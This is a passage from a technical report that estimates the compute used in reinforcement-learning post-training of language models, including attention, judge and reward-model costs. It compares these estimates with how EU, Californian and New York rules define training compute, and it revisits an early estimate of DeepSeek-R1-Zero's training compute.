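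*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses the same weights for operations when it reports that compute per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to one million tokens. Weighted figures like this are useful for comparing speed or cost, but they need converting before they can go into a count of operations.

### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces the search through earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size. The model updates this memory at each token, which takes the same compute at token 100 as at token 100,000. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, in which the memory is a matrix. At each token, the model fades the matrix's old contents, at a different rate for each dimension, and then corrects the matrix by the difference between the value it predicts and the new value.

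*MiniMax-01* (2025) gives a formula for the total training compute of its version, called lightning attention:

72 × (tokens) × (layers) × (width)² × [1 + 1 / (2 × heads) + 5 / (18 × width)]

The factor of 72 is 6 × 12 and comes from the usual 6ND for a standard model. The bracket does not contain the sequence length, and it equals 1.008 with 64 heads and a width of 6,144. However, the model was poor at retrieving details from earlier text, so the developers kept ordinary attention in one layer out of eight, as MiniMax-M1 also does. The part of the attention term that grows with length is therefore an eighth of what it would be in a dense model of the same dimensions.

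The table compares the designs by how much attention adds to the parameter compute during generation.

| Design | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (compressed) | 46% | 367% | 1,469% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (sparse) | 38% | 67% | 133% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (compressed further, sparse) | 8% | 15% | 34% |
| Dense model, width 8,192 | 4% | 33% | 130% |
| The same with linear attention in seven of eight layers | 1% | 5% | 17% |

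*MiniMax-M1* reports that its model needs about 25% of the FLOP that DeepSeek-R1 needs to generate 100,000 tokens. The MiniMax model's active parameters alone take 92 billion FLOP per token, which implies 370 billion or somewhat more for DeepSeek-R1. By the derivation above, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 320 billion FLOP per token over that length with expanded keys and values, and about 920 billion with the compressed version it uses for generation. MiniMax probably used the expanded form for its comparison. If so, its model saves more arithmetic in generation than the published figure suggests, and estimating DeepSeek-R1's generation compute from that figure would give less than half the real amount.

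## How much do reward models and judges add?

The multiplier counts only the passes by the policy and its frozen copy. If other models score the rollouts, they can add from a few per cent of the policy's compute to several times the policy's compute. The amount depends on the scoring model's size, the number of calls per rollout, and the number of tokens the model reads and writes in each call.

### Rules, reward models and judges

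Rule checks and unit tests score a rollout without using any model FLOP. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, which checked each response's final answer and format.

A rule can't assess whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so Guo and colleagues added a reward model for the second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. A reward model reads the prompt and the response in a single forward pass. If it has M active parameters, the compute per rollout is

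2 × M × (tokens read)

When prompts are short, a reward model as large as the policy adds 2N per token, which raises a count of 8N by 25%. Unlike PPO's critic, it stays fixed during the run, so it needs no backward pass. Training it beforehand takes the usual 6M per token.

A judge is a language model that reads the response and then writes an assessment, sometimes after long reasoning. Each token it writes takes another forward pass. With J active parameters, the compute per rollout is

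2 × J × (calls per rollout) × (tokens read + tokens written per call)

If a recipe uses several judges of different sizes, the total judge compute is the sum over all of them. Very long inputs add an attention term, as they do for the policy.

### When judging takes more compute than the policy

Suppose a policy with 32 billion parameters writes responses of 8,000 tokens. At 8N, each response takes 2.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A judge of the same size reads the 8,000 tokens once and writes 1,000:

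2 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8,000 + 1,000) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

This adds 28%. The table shows how that percentage changes with the size of the judge and the number of calls, assuming every call reads the whole response.

| Calls per response | Judge with 8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 128 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 28% | 113% |
| 4 | 28% | 113% | 450% |
| 8 | 56% | 225% | 900% |

Judging uses more compute than the policy does when the number of judge calls times the ratio of judge size to policy size exceeds 3.6. For a policy with a multiplier of 12, the threshold is 5.3.

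The judge can read far fewer tokens than the response contains, because a developer may show it only the final answer. If 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens are reasoning hidden from the judge, and the question and grading instructions take 500 tokens, one call by the 32-billion-parameter judge processes 2,500 tokens and adds only 8%.

### Separate calls for each criterion

For open-ended tasks, many recipes use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives the question, the response and one criterion, and writes a single token, true or false. Writing the verdict takes almost no compute, but the judge must read the response once per criterion. With eight criteria of 100 tokens each, the 32-billion-parameter judge would add just over 200%.

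Caching can remove most of this. If the criterion comes at the end of the prompt, the software can process the response once and reuse the stored keys and values for the other seven calls. The addition then falls to about 28%. Putting all eight criteria into one call has nearly the same effect.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging whole rubrics, but cost only 1.8 to 2.4 times as much without a cache, mainly because the judge generates output for every criterion either way. Compute probably rose by more than the price, because providers usually charge more for an output token than for an input token, while each takes about 2J FLOP.

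Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges for a policy with 4 billion parameters. Their science questions have 7.5 criteria on average, and the judge assesses one criterion at a time. One judge, with 8 billion parameters, writes its verdicts. Without a cache, reading the responses alone takes

2 × (8 / 4) × 7.5 = 30N per response token

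which is three times the policy's own 10N with a reference model. With a perfect cache, it would take 4N. The alternative was a probe, a small classifier that takes the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after it has read the response and criterion, and outputs a probability. It writes nothing, so its compute follows the reward-model formula with 7.5 calls, or 6.4N without a cache.

The large judge used 24.98 hours of judge time, 10.7 times the probe's 2.33. It has only 4.7 times as many parameters, so the rest of the difference must come from writing the verdicts or from less efficient processing. Judge time is also hard to convert into FLOP. The run with the large judge lasted 11.2 hours, so the 24.98 hours include calls that ran in parallel. If several of those calls shared a chip, multiplying judge time by the chip's peak rate would count the same chip more than once.

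An outsider can't assume that the developer chose the largest judge available, because a smaller one can produce a better policy. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe had a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.506 for a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Why the number of judge chips is a poor guide

*RAR^2* (2026), a method that gives less weight to unreliable judgments, gives a nearly complete declaration. Each step uses 16 prompts with 16 responses each, and the judge makes five judgments per response. Eight passes over 4,000 medical prompts produce 512,000 responses and 2.56 million judgments. The list of settings omits response length and the number of tokens the judge writes.

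The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters but only about 5.1 billion active ones, so taking its size from its name would overstate the compute 23 times. The judge ran on 16 Nvidia H20 chips, while training took 8 chips for one policy and 32 for another:

| Policy | Active parameters | Judge chips per training chip | Judge FLOP compared with an 8N policy |
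|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 0.5 | 1.9 times |

The last column is for a judge that reads each response five times without a cache, and it excludes the tokens the judge writes. Judging takes a larger share of the arithmetic for the second policy than for the first, but its share of the chips is only a quarter as large, because the second policy has fewer active parameters but far more in total, and all of them have to fit in the training chips' memory. If all five judgments use the same input, a cache could cut the reading to a single pass, or 0.3 to 0.4 times the policy's compute.

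*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes replacing the judge used in online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of fresh answers that a judge has ranked. The developers switched from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which needs four nodes (groups of chips in one server), to Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one node and matched or beat the larger model on three tests of judging. The smaller model needs less hardware but takes 23% more FLOP per token, because all of its 27 billion parameters are active, compared with 22 billion in the larger one. A third candidate, with about 3 billion active parameters, would have taken about a seventh as many FLOP per token as the larger model, but scored 10 points lower on one of the tests.

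### The Thomson declaration

Unusually, the report on the Thomson models lists judges on separate lines in a table of training compute. Chen and colleagues calculate every line from chip time, at a peak rate of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. They reserved 32 chips for judges throughout each reinforcement-learning stage.

| Stage | Utilisation | Large model: chips × hours | Large model: FLOP | Small model: chips × hours | Small model: FLOP |
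|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 85.0 ± 1.2% | 128 × 283.9 | 2.50 × 10²³ | 128 × 94.4 | 8.33 × 10²² |
| DPO, stage 1 | 66.4 ± 1.8% | 64 × 6.2 | 2.13 × 10²¹ | 16 × 7.9 | 6.76 × 10²⁰ |
| DPO, stage 2 | 66.4 ± 1.8% | 64 × 9.5 | 3.25 × 10²¹ | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning 1, policy | 35.0 ± 16.5% | 208 × 64.0 | 3.76 × 10²² | 96 × 117.4 | 3.19 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning 1, judges | same | 32 × 64.0 | 5.80 × 10²¹ | 32 × 117.4 | 1.06 × 10²² |
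| Reinforcement learning 2, policy | 56.3 ± 19.3% | 224 × 137.3 | 1.40 × 10²³ | 176 × 38.3 | 3.08 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning 2, judges | same | 32 × 137.3 | 2.00 × 10²² | 32 × 38.3 | 5.59 × 10²¹ |
| Total | | 87,842 chip-hours | 4.60 × 10²³ | 35,207 chip-hours | 1.63 × 10²³ |

By these figures, judges account for 13% of the large model's reinforcement-learning compute and 21% of the small model's. Chen and colleagues include judge compute in the totals they compare with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but this does not settle whether existing rules require it to be counted.

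Chen and colleagues estimated utilisation from the small model's training and applied the same percentage to the policy chips and the judge chips, without measuring the judges. The judges' share of compute is therefore just their share of the chips. In the large model's first stage, 32 judge chips and 208 policy chips give a ratio of 15%. The single percentage also covers two different jobs within the policy chips, 128 of which run updates while 80 generate rollouts. The judges' real utilisation could be higher or lower than the assumed figure, because they spend much of their time processing text, which uses chips more fully than generating it, but may also sit idle while they wait for rollouts.

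Even if the percentage is right on average, its spread is wide. Percentages one spread below and above the mean put the large model's judge compute between 3.1 × 10²¹ and 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in the first stage, and between 1.3 × 10²² and 2.7 × 10²² FLOP in the second. Full utilisation would give 5.2 × 10²² FLOP for both stages together, which is an upper limit if the judges use 16-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues normally convert the models they host to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak rate. If they did this for the judges, the upper limit would double as well.

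The utilisation figures may also be too high across the board. Chen and colleagues put their mid-training at 200 billion tokens, and the large model has 17 billion active parameters. If this was the continued pre-training in the table, 6ND gives

6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

which is a twelfth of the declared 2.50 × 10²³ and implies a utilisation of about 7%, not 85%. The declared figure is also well above the usual range of 20% to 60%. It may be the share of time the chips were busy rather than the share of their peak rate that they achieved. If the reinforcement-learning figures came from the same kind of measurement, the judge lines are too high as well. Both models would stay far below the EU threshold in any case.

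The declaration shows how many chips the developers set aside for judging and for how long, but not whether they ran a large judge on few tokens or a small judge on many. The policy's multiplier is 8 because it has no reference model and the software reuses the probabilities recorded during generation. At equal utilisation, judge compute equal to 15% of the policy's would allow a judge with as many active parameters as the policy to process about 0.6 tokens per rollout token. A judge a tenth of that size could process about 6.

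### How fact-checking multiplies the calls

Chen and colleagues use many judge-based rewards, and the number of calls differs greatly between them. A judge checks a response against a full list of formatting instructions in one call, and another single call covers the style of a whole report. Checking the facts in a research report takes far more, in three steps:

1. A judge goes through the report paragraph by paragraph and extracts individual claims. Each call finds the relevant sentences, rewrites them to stand alone and splits them into claims. Other rewards then reuse the list.
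2. For each paragraph with citations, the software fetches the cited documents. A judge checks the paragraph's claims in batches against one chunk of the documents after another until it reaches a verdict.
3. For each claim that has no citation, or whose cited documents turn out to be irrelevant, a judge decides whether the claims already verified imply it.

As an illustration of the scale, suppose a report has 6,000 tokens, 20 paragraphs and 60 claims, with two chunks of evidence per paragraph.

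| Step | Calls | Tokens per call | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Checking against documents | 40 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| Checking against verified claims | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 80 | | 300,000 |

If the policy read 30,000 tokens of evidence before writing the report, its compute at 8N per token would be 288,000N. A judge of the same size would use 600,000N, about twice as much, and a judge a tenth of the size would add 21%. Without batching, the second step would need a separate call for each of the 120 claims, and the total would rise to 780,000 tokens.

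The number of calls also changes as the policy learns. During the small model's first stage, the share of claims without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. Claims without a citation skip the document check, the step that uses the most compute, so more claims went through that check as the policy improved. Calls per rollout therefore depend partly on how the run goes, as response length does, and a developer can declare the average only afterwards.

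The size of the judge varies too. Chen and colleagues use smaller models for simple judgments and reserve full reasoning for the hardest ones, so a single judge size and call count would not describe their recipe. An outsider would need the number of calls and tokens per call for each judge model, or the total tokens each one processed.

As a rough guide to volume, the software looked up about 2,600 documents per step in a published test run of 125 steps, for fact-checking and for the policy's own research. A local store supplied 98.2% of them, which reduces requests to the document service, but the judge still has to process the text.

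### Judges run by another company

Some developers use a judge that another company hosts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge. The paper gives the policy model, the batch size (96), the number of responses per prompt (16) and the context length (3,584 tokens). OpenAI has not published gpt-4o-mini's parameter count, so J in the formula is unknown.

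The judge's size is unknown, but if it reads each response once and writes little, a judge with 10 billion active parameters would add 35% to an 8N count, and one with 100 billion would add 350%. A judge with about 28 billion would use as much compute as the policy. These percentages don't depend on whether the batch size of 96 counts prompts or responses, because that changes the judge's compute and the policy's by the same factor.

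The developer can usually supply everything except J. Providers charge by the token, so the bill records how many tokens the judge read and wrote, and often how many came from a cache. An outsider with these totals can state the judge's compute as a multiple of J and give a range.

The price paid is a weak guide to J because it includes the provider's margin and may differ from the list price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the bill for a DeepSeek judge was 1.34 times the cost at DeepSeek's list prices when the judge assessed criteria separately, and 1.70 times when it assessed whole rubrics. The model behind the interface can also change. Xie and colleagues point out that reproducing a run with a proprietary judge depends on access to a fixed version of the model.

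A count based on the developer's own chips also misses external judging. The Thomson software can send scoring requests either to the judges on the cluster or to a hosted model. The 32-chip lines leave out the compute that any requests to a hosted model used on someone else's chips.

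## Which of this computation counts as training under existing rules?

The compute a developer has to report may be less than the total used in a run, because regulators exempt some of it. In the EU, the rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

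The European Commission approved the English text in July 2025 and issued the final version in November. The Slovak edition of that final version, *Usmernenie k AI modelu na vseobecne ucely*, has the same rules in its annex as the July text. Only the paragraph numbers and the rounding in a few worked examples differ.

### Two definitions of training compute

The AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". For other models, the European Commission defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models with systemic risk, and to decide whether a model has it, the Commission uses cumulative training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

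The annex lists several exemptions from cumulative compute. Providers need not include

- the training of auxiliary models such as value functions (critics) and reward models
- the recomputation of activations to save memory
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data
- the training of a parent model used for distillation.

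The narrower definition has no list of its own, but anything exempt from the wider one should fall outside it too.

The table applies both definitions to a run that uses every kind of pass described so far. The run trains with PPO and has a critic, a reference model and a reward model, all as large as the policy. It discards 40% of its generated tokens after scoring them, uses each remaining rollout once, and recomputes all activations during the update. "Out" means the provider need not include the item.

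| Computation | FLOP per trained token | Direct contribution to updates | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the policy | 6N | in | in |
| Generating the rollouts used in the update | 2N | unclear | in |
| Generating discarded rollouts | 1.3N | probably out | in |
| Reference and old-policy passes | 4N | unclear | in |
| Critic's predictions | 2N | unclear | unclear |
| Scoring by a reward model or judge | 3.3N | unclear | unclear |
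| Training the critic | 6N | out | out |
| Recomputing activations | 2N | out | out |
| Training the reward model beforehand | not part of the run | out | out |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | not part of the run | out | out |

The chips perform 26.7N operations per trained token. Between 13.3N and 18.7N of these count as cumulative compute, depending on the two unclear items. Under the narrower definition, the figure could range from 6N to about 17N.

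### Generation and discarded rollouts

The annex does not mention rollouts, but it covers synthetic data. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider should count the forward passes that generated the data, including any data later discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer could not have picked the 10 without generating the rest. The same reasoning applies to groups of rollouts in which every answer gets the same score, since the software cannot identify those groups until it has generated and scored them.

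It probably also applies to the answers that some developers generate before a run to remove prompts that are too easy. Those answers help determine what the model trains on, even though measuring the difficulty of prompts looks like a diagnostic use.

Failed experiments in generating synthetic data are exempt if the developer discards the results. A discarded rollout therefore counts if it belongs to the run that produced the model, but not if it belongs to an abandoned experiment. The annex does not address a run that becomes unstable and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The updates made between that checkpoint and the restart do not carry over into the final model, so a provider could reasonably treat them as a failed experiment. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches of this kind.

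A developer might also try to use the exemption for public data by publishing its rollouts. The Commission exempts such data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason hardly applies to text that the developer's own model has just generated for its own training, but the exemption's wording does not rule out this use.

Whether generation counts under the narrower definition depends on the meaning of "directly". Erben and colleagues define cumulative compute with nearly the same phrase, and include any process that creates inputs for the update from the model's current state. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so leaving out the search would omit more than 99% of the compute.

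By that reading, generating rollouts contributes directly to the update. However, the Commission uses the phrase for the narrower of its two definitions, and the AI Act mentions synthetic data generation only in connection with cumulative compute. A provider could therefore argue that only the update counts, which would reduce a basic count of 8N to 6N.

### Passes by the reference model, critic and judges

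The exemption for auxiliary models covers the compute used to train them, with no mention of the compute used to run them. The reference model's forward passes are used to calculate part of the loss, so they fall under the general rule for cumulative compute.

Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for direct preference optimization, which also compares the policy with a frozen copy. They count the frozen copy's passes because its probabilities would be useless for training any other model. In their example, Tülu 405B, these passes and the updates together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model's training, so counting the passes hardly changes the total.

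The compute used to train a critic is exempt, but the compute used for its predictions should count under the general rule, because those predictions help determine how strongly each token is reinforced. The exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". If the policy and critic share parameters, this conflicts with the annex's requirement that providers include any compute that directly contributes to the model's updates, because training the critic also updates the policy.

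The annex doesn't mention the forward passes of reward models and judges either. The best argument for counting them is that their scores determine what the policy learns. The exemptions also seem to cover training a helper model but not running it. For example, a developer may leave out the compute used to train a model that generates synthetic data, but must count the forward passes that generate the data. However, the Commission states this rule for synthetic data but not for scores, and it presents its exemptions as examples that may change.

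Erben and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to count the compute that another model uses to score answers. In their case study of direct preference optimization, they class an outside model's ratings as reusable data, which they would exclude. Elsewhere they recommend counting the inference of frozen preference models. The timing of the scoring may reconcile the two positions. A developer can store ratings of a fixed set of answers and use them for another model, but a judge in a reinforcement-learning loop scores answers that the current policy has just written. The judge's compute therefore counts under their own test, which is whether the computation depends on the model's current state.

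The developers of the Thomson models included judge compute in their totals, which is the safer choice for a provider. If the judge runs on another company's hardware, the general rule still seems to apply, although the provider may be unable to measure the compute.

Counting the two unclear items can put a model over a threshold. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training and then trained on 2.5 trillion rollout tokens in a run like the one in the table. The total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP without those items and 1.03 × 10²⁵ with them, just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵.

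### The objection to counting synthetic data

In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They based their guidance on that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They argue that such data resembles text written by people because a developer can use it to train several models. It is also hard to tell how much of a dataset is synthetic or which model generated it. They also object to treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it, because both use the same compute to train on it.

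Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute, and the Commission followed the recital. The Commission's exemption depends on whether the data is public, not on who generated it. A company that buys a private synthetic dataset should therefore count the compute used to generate it, even though the seller may be the only one who knows the amount.

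The objection is much weaker for reinforcement learning because the developer knows which model generated the rollouts. Rollouts also depend on the policy's current state and lose much of their value for other models. Erben and colleagues themselves include reinforcement-learning loops in which the model's outputs become its training data.

### What the 30% margin allows

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. If a provider reports 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total may be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 13 × 10²⁴, so the reported figure may be up to 23% below or 43% above the true total.

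The margin applies to total training compute, so an error in the reinforcement-learning part matters less when that part is small. If reinforcement learning makes up 20% of the reported total and the rest is exact, its true compute can be up to 2.5 times the reported amount and stay within the margin. If it makes up half, the limit is 1.6 times.

Miscounting passes can push a report that covers only reinforcement learning past the allowed margin of error. Reporting 6N for an 8N run understates the compute by a third of the reported figure, which is outside the margin, while reporting 8N for a 10N run understates it by 25%, which is within the margin.

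The European Commission accepts estimates from either the recipe or chip time. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean, because the two differed by an average factor of 1.4 in the runs the team compared. That difference is larger than the margin, so a provider's choice of method can matter.

Chip time also includes exempt work. For the run in the table, a provider that reported all 26.7N operations would overstate the cumulative compute. The correct figure would be 30% lower, exactly at the limit, if the unclear items count, and 50% lower if they don't.

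All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so providers cannot report figures in 8-bit equivalents.

The annex's general formula for estimating compute from the recipe does not suit reinforcement learning. The annex defines a full pass as a forward pass plus a backward pass, and explains that compute is the number of full passes times the operations in each. The printed equation, however, uses the number of forward passes instead. The two numbers are the same in pre-training, but in a basic reinforcement-learning run each token goes through two forward passes and one backward pass. The correct count is 8N operations per token, while the equation gives 12N and the explanation gives 6N.

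### A footnote that approves 6ND for any context length

The annex also gives the 6ND rule, which it writes as 6PD, for some "large" dense language models. A footnote defines a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. This condition is meant to make the attention term negligible.

The Commission's test appears to come from Kaplan and colleagues, but they compare one twelfth of the context length with the model's width rather than its number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a context of 128,000 tokens passes the Commission's test but fails the original one. One twelfth of its context length is about 10,700. The model's parameter count is 750,000 times that number, while its width is less than half of it.

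Every language model in practical use would pass the Commission's version. Even at a context of one million tokens, a model passes if it has significantly more than 83,000 parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model passes at 128,000 tokens, but attention adds 260% to the parameter compute, so 6ND would leave out 72% of the compute for the update.

The original test is not strict enough for a 30% margin either. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention takes as much compute as the parameters do when the width is exactly one twelfth of the context length. To keep the attention term below 30%, the context has to be shorter than 3.6 times the width:

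| Width | Original test fails above | Attention reaches 30% at | Attention reaches 10% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 49,000 tokens | 14,700 tokens | 4,900 tokens |
| 8,192 | 98,000 tokens | 29,500 tokens | 9,800 tokens |

These lengths assume that all sequences are equally long. If lengths vary, the mean has to be lower still.

The European Commission's final text still mistakenly compares the number of parameters with the context length. It also cites footnote 16 as the source, although Kaplan and colleagues' paper is in footnote 15. Providers must meet the 30% accuracy requirement whichever formula they use, so a provider with long rollouts should add the attention term even if the text suggests it is unnecessary.

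### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Compute it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | direct contributions to updates |
| EU: modified model | one-third of the original model's training compute | the modification |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | cumulative compute |
| California: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | original training and later modifications |
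| New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | training |
| Draft treaty | 10²³ FLOP | post-training |

The first EU threshold is only an indication. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, but a model that only transcribes speech would not qualify. At the 10²⁵ threshold, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting it or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. Providers may therefore need an estimate before reinforcement learning has finished, when the final response lengths are still unknown. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

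The annex doesn't explain how the 30% margin applies near a threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the report would still be within the margin.

The one-third rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying that model would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only pre-training is counted. At 8N FLOP per token, a company would have to train on about 3.7 trillion rollout tokens to reach it, over 300 times as many as in the *Olmo 3* run. Most reinforcement learning by outside companies is likely to stay far below this.

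California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its compute total, but does not specify whether generation, reference passes or judge models count. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because they expected the lower threshold to cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

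The draft treaty is a 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training alone, so the definition of training compute would matter far more than it does for a total that is mostly pre-training. With a 32-billion-parameter policy and the run from the table, a developer could train on up to 520 billion tokens within the limit if only the policy's updates counted, but 117 billion if every operation did.

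## How far off was an estimate made before the recipe was published?

In January 2025, an outside analyst estimated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Several settings were unknown at the time, and DeepSeek published them eight months later. With the analyst's response length and compute per token, the published settings give about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 100 times less than the estimate. A fuller count of the passes gives about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, 36 times less than the estimate.

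### The estimate of January 2025

The paper that accompanied DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 described the training method but omitted several settings. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, filled the gaps and calculated

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 rollouts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² tokens

At 8 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, this comes to roughly 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

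Erdil read the number of steps and the mean length from the paper's figures. The paper didn't give the number of questions per batch or the number of rollouts per question, so Erdil took 1,024 and 64 from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, along with the assumption that each batch feeds only one update. Erdil called the batch settings the biggest source of uncertainty, and warned that a batch of 512 questions was quite plausible and would halve the result.

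The 8 FLOP consist of 4 for generation, including attention, and 4 for the backward pass. Erdil didn't count a separate forward pass for the update, assuming that the first update on each batch could reuse the one from generation. DeepSeek's software doesn't do this. Guo and colleagues describe separate modules for generation, reference passes and training, so the estimate leaves out at least two forward passes, or 4 FLOP per parameter and token.

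### The settings published in September 2025

The version of the paper in *Nature* went through peer review, and DeepSeek added technical details in response to the referees, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues now gave these settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero:

- 10,400 training steps, each on 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts
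- 8,192 rollouts generated at a time, split into 16 mini-batches and used once
- a maximum length of 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200, and 65,536 after that
- a drift penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and a new reference model every 400 steps.

The caption of the length curve defines a step as a single update of the policy. One rollout iteration therefore covers 16 steps, and the run had 650 iterations. Both ways of counting give the same number of rollouts:

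10,400 × 512 = 650 × 8,192 ≈ 5.3 million

Without that definition, a reader could have multiplied 10,400 steps by 8,192 rollouts and reached a total 16 times too high.

At Erdil's mean length of 4,000 tokens, the policy generated 2.1 × 10¹⁰ tokens. Erdil's 8 FLOP per parameter then give

8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

### Correcting the length and the number of passes

The mean of 4,000 tokens describes roughly the first 8,000 steps, which the January paper covered. The run continued for another 2,400 steps. Guo and colleagues report that response length jumped substantially at step 8,200, when the length limit doubled. They plot the average length over the run but don't give an overall mean in their training details.

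Two other figures suggest how long the late responses were. Erdil put the average at about 8,000 tokens by the end of the January curve. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that the finished model used an average of 11,000 tokens per puzzle, though this is only a loose guide because the puzzles differ from the training questions. If responses averaged 4,000 tokens up to step 8,200 and 11,000 afterwards, the mean for the whole run is about 5,500, and the policy generated 2.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

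The number of passes also has to go up. Generation, the update and the reference model make 10N. Since each batch feeds 16 updates, the software probably also needed an old-policy pass, for a total of 12N. Attention then adds 46% to generation and 14% to the other passes at 4,000 tokens, and 126% and 37% at 11,000. The average over the run comes to about 16N:

16 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

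The late response length is the weakest input. With 8,000 tokens instead of 11,000, the total is 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and with 16,000 it is 2.3 × 10²². Dropping the old-policy pass reduces the main figure to 1.5 × 10²². Attention could add somewhat more compute if response lengths varied widely within each batch.

These uncertainties are too small to explain the early estimate's error. If every response had run to its maximum length, the policy would have generated 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens, about a tenth of the 2 trillion that Erdil assumed. The total compute, including all the passes and the attention for such long responses, would then be about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the estimate.

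### Where the error came from

The table shows each of Erdil's inputs divided by the corresponding published or corrected value. A ratio above 1 means the input was too high.

| Input | January 2025 estimate | Published or corrected value | Estimate divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.77 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
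| Mean response length | 4,000 | about 5,500 | 0.73 |
| FLOP per parameter and token | 8 | about 16 | 0.50 |
| Total FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² | 36 |

On their own, the two guessed batch settings would have made the estimate 128 times too high. The other three inputs were too low, which reduced the error by a factor of about 3.6. Correcting only the number of passes and the response length would therefore have made the estimate worse.

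The same error can also be counted in rollout iterations. Each iteration used 512 questions, the alternative Erdil had mentioned, so the guess of 1,024 was twice the real number. Erdil's warning about the batch was correct, but the larger mistake, which he did not flag, was to assume one update per batch. That assumption turned 8,000 updates into 8,000 iterations when the real run had 650, an overestimate by a factor of about 12.3. Multiplying this by the factors of 2 for questions and 4 for rollouts gives the same 98 as the first three rows of the table.

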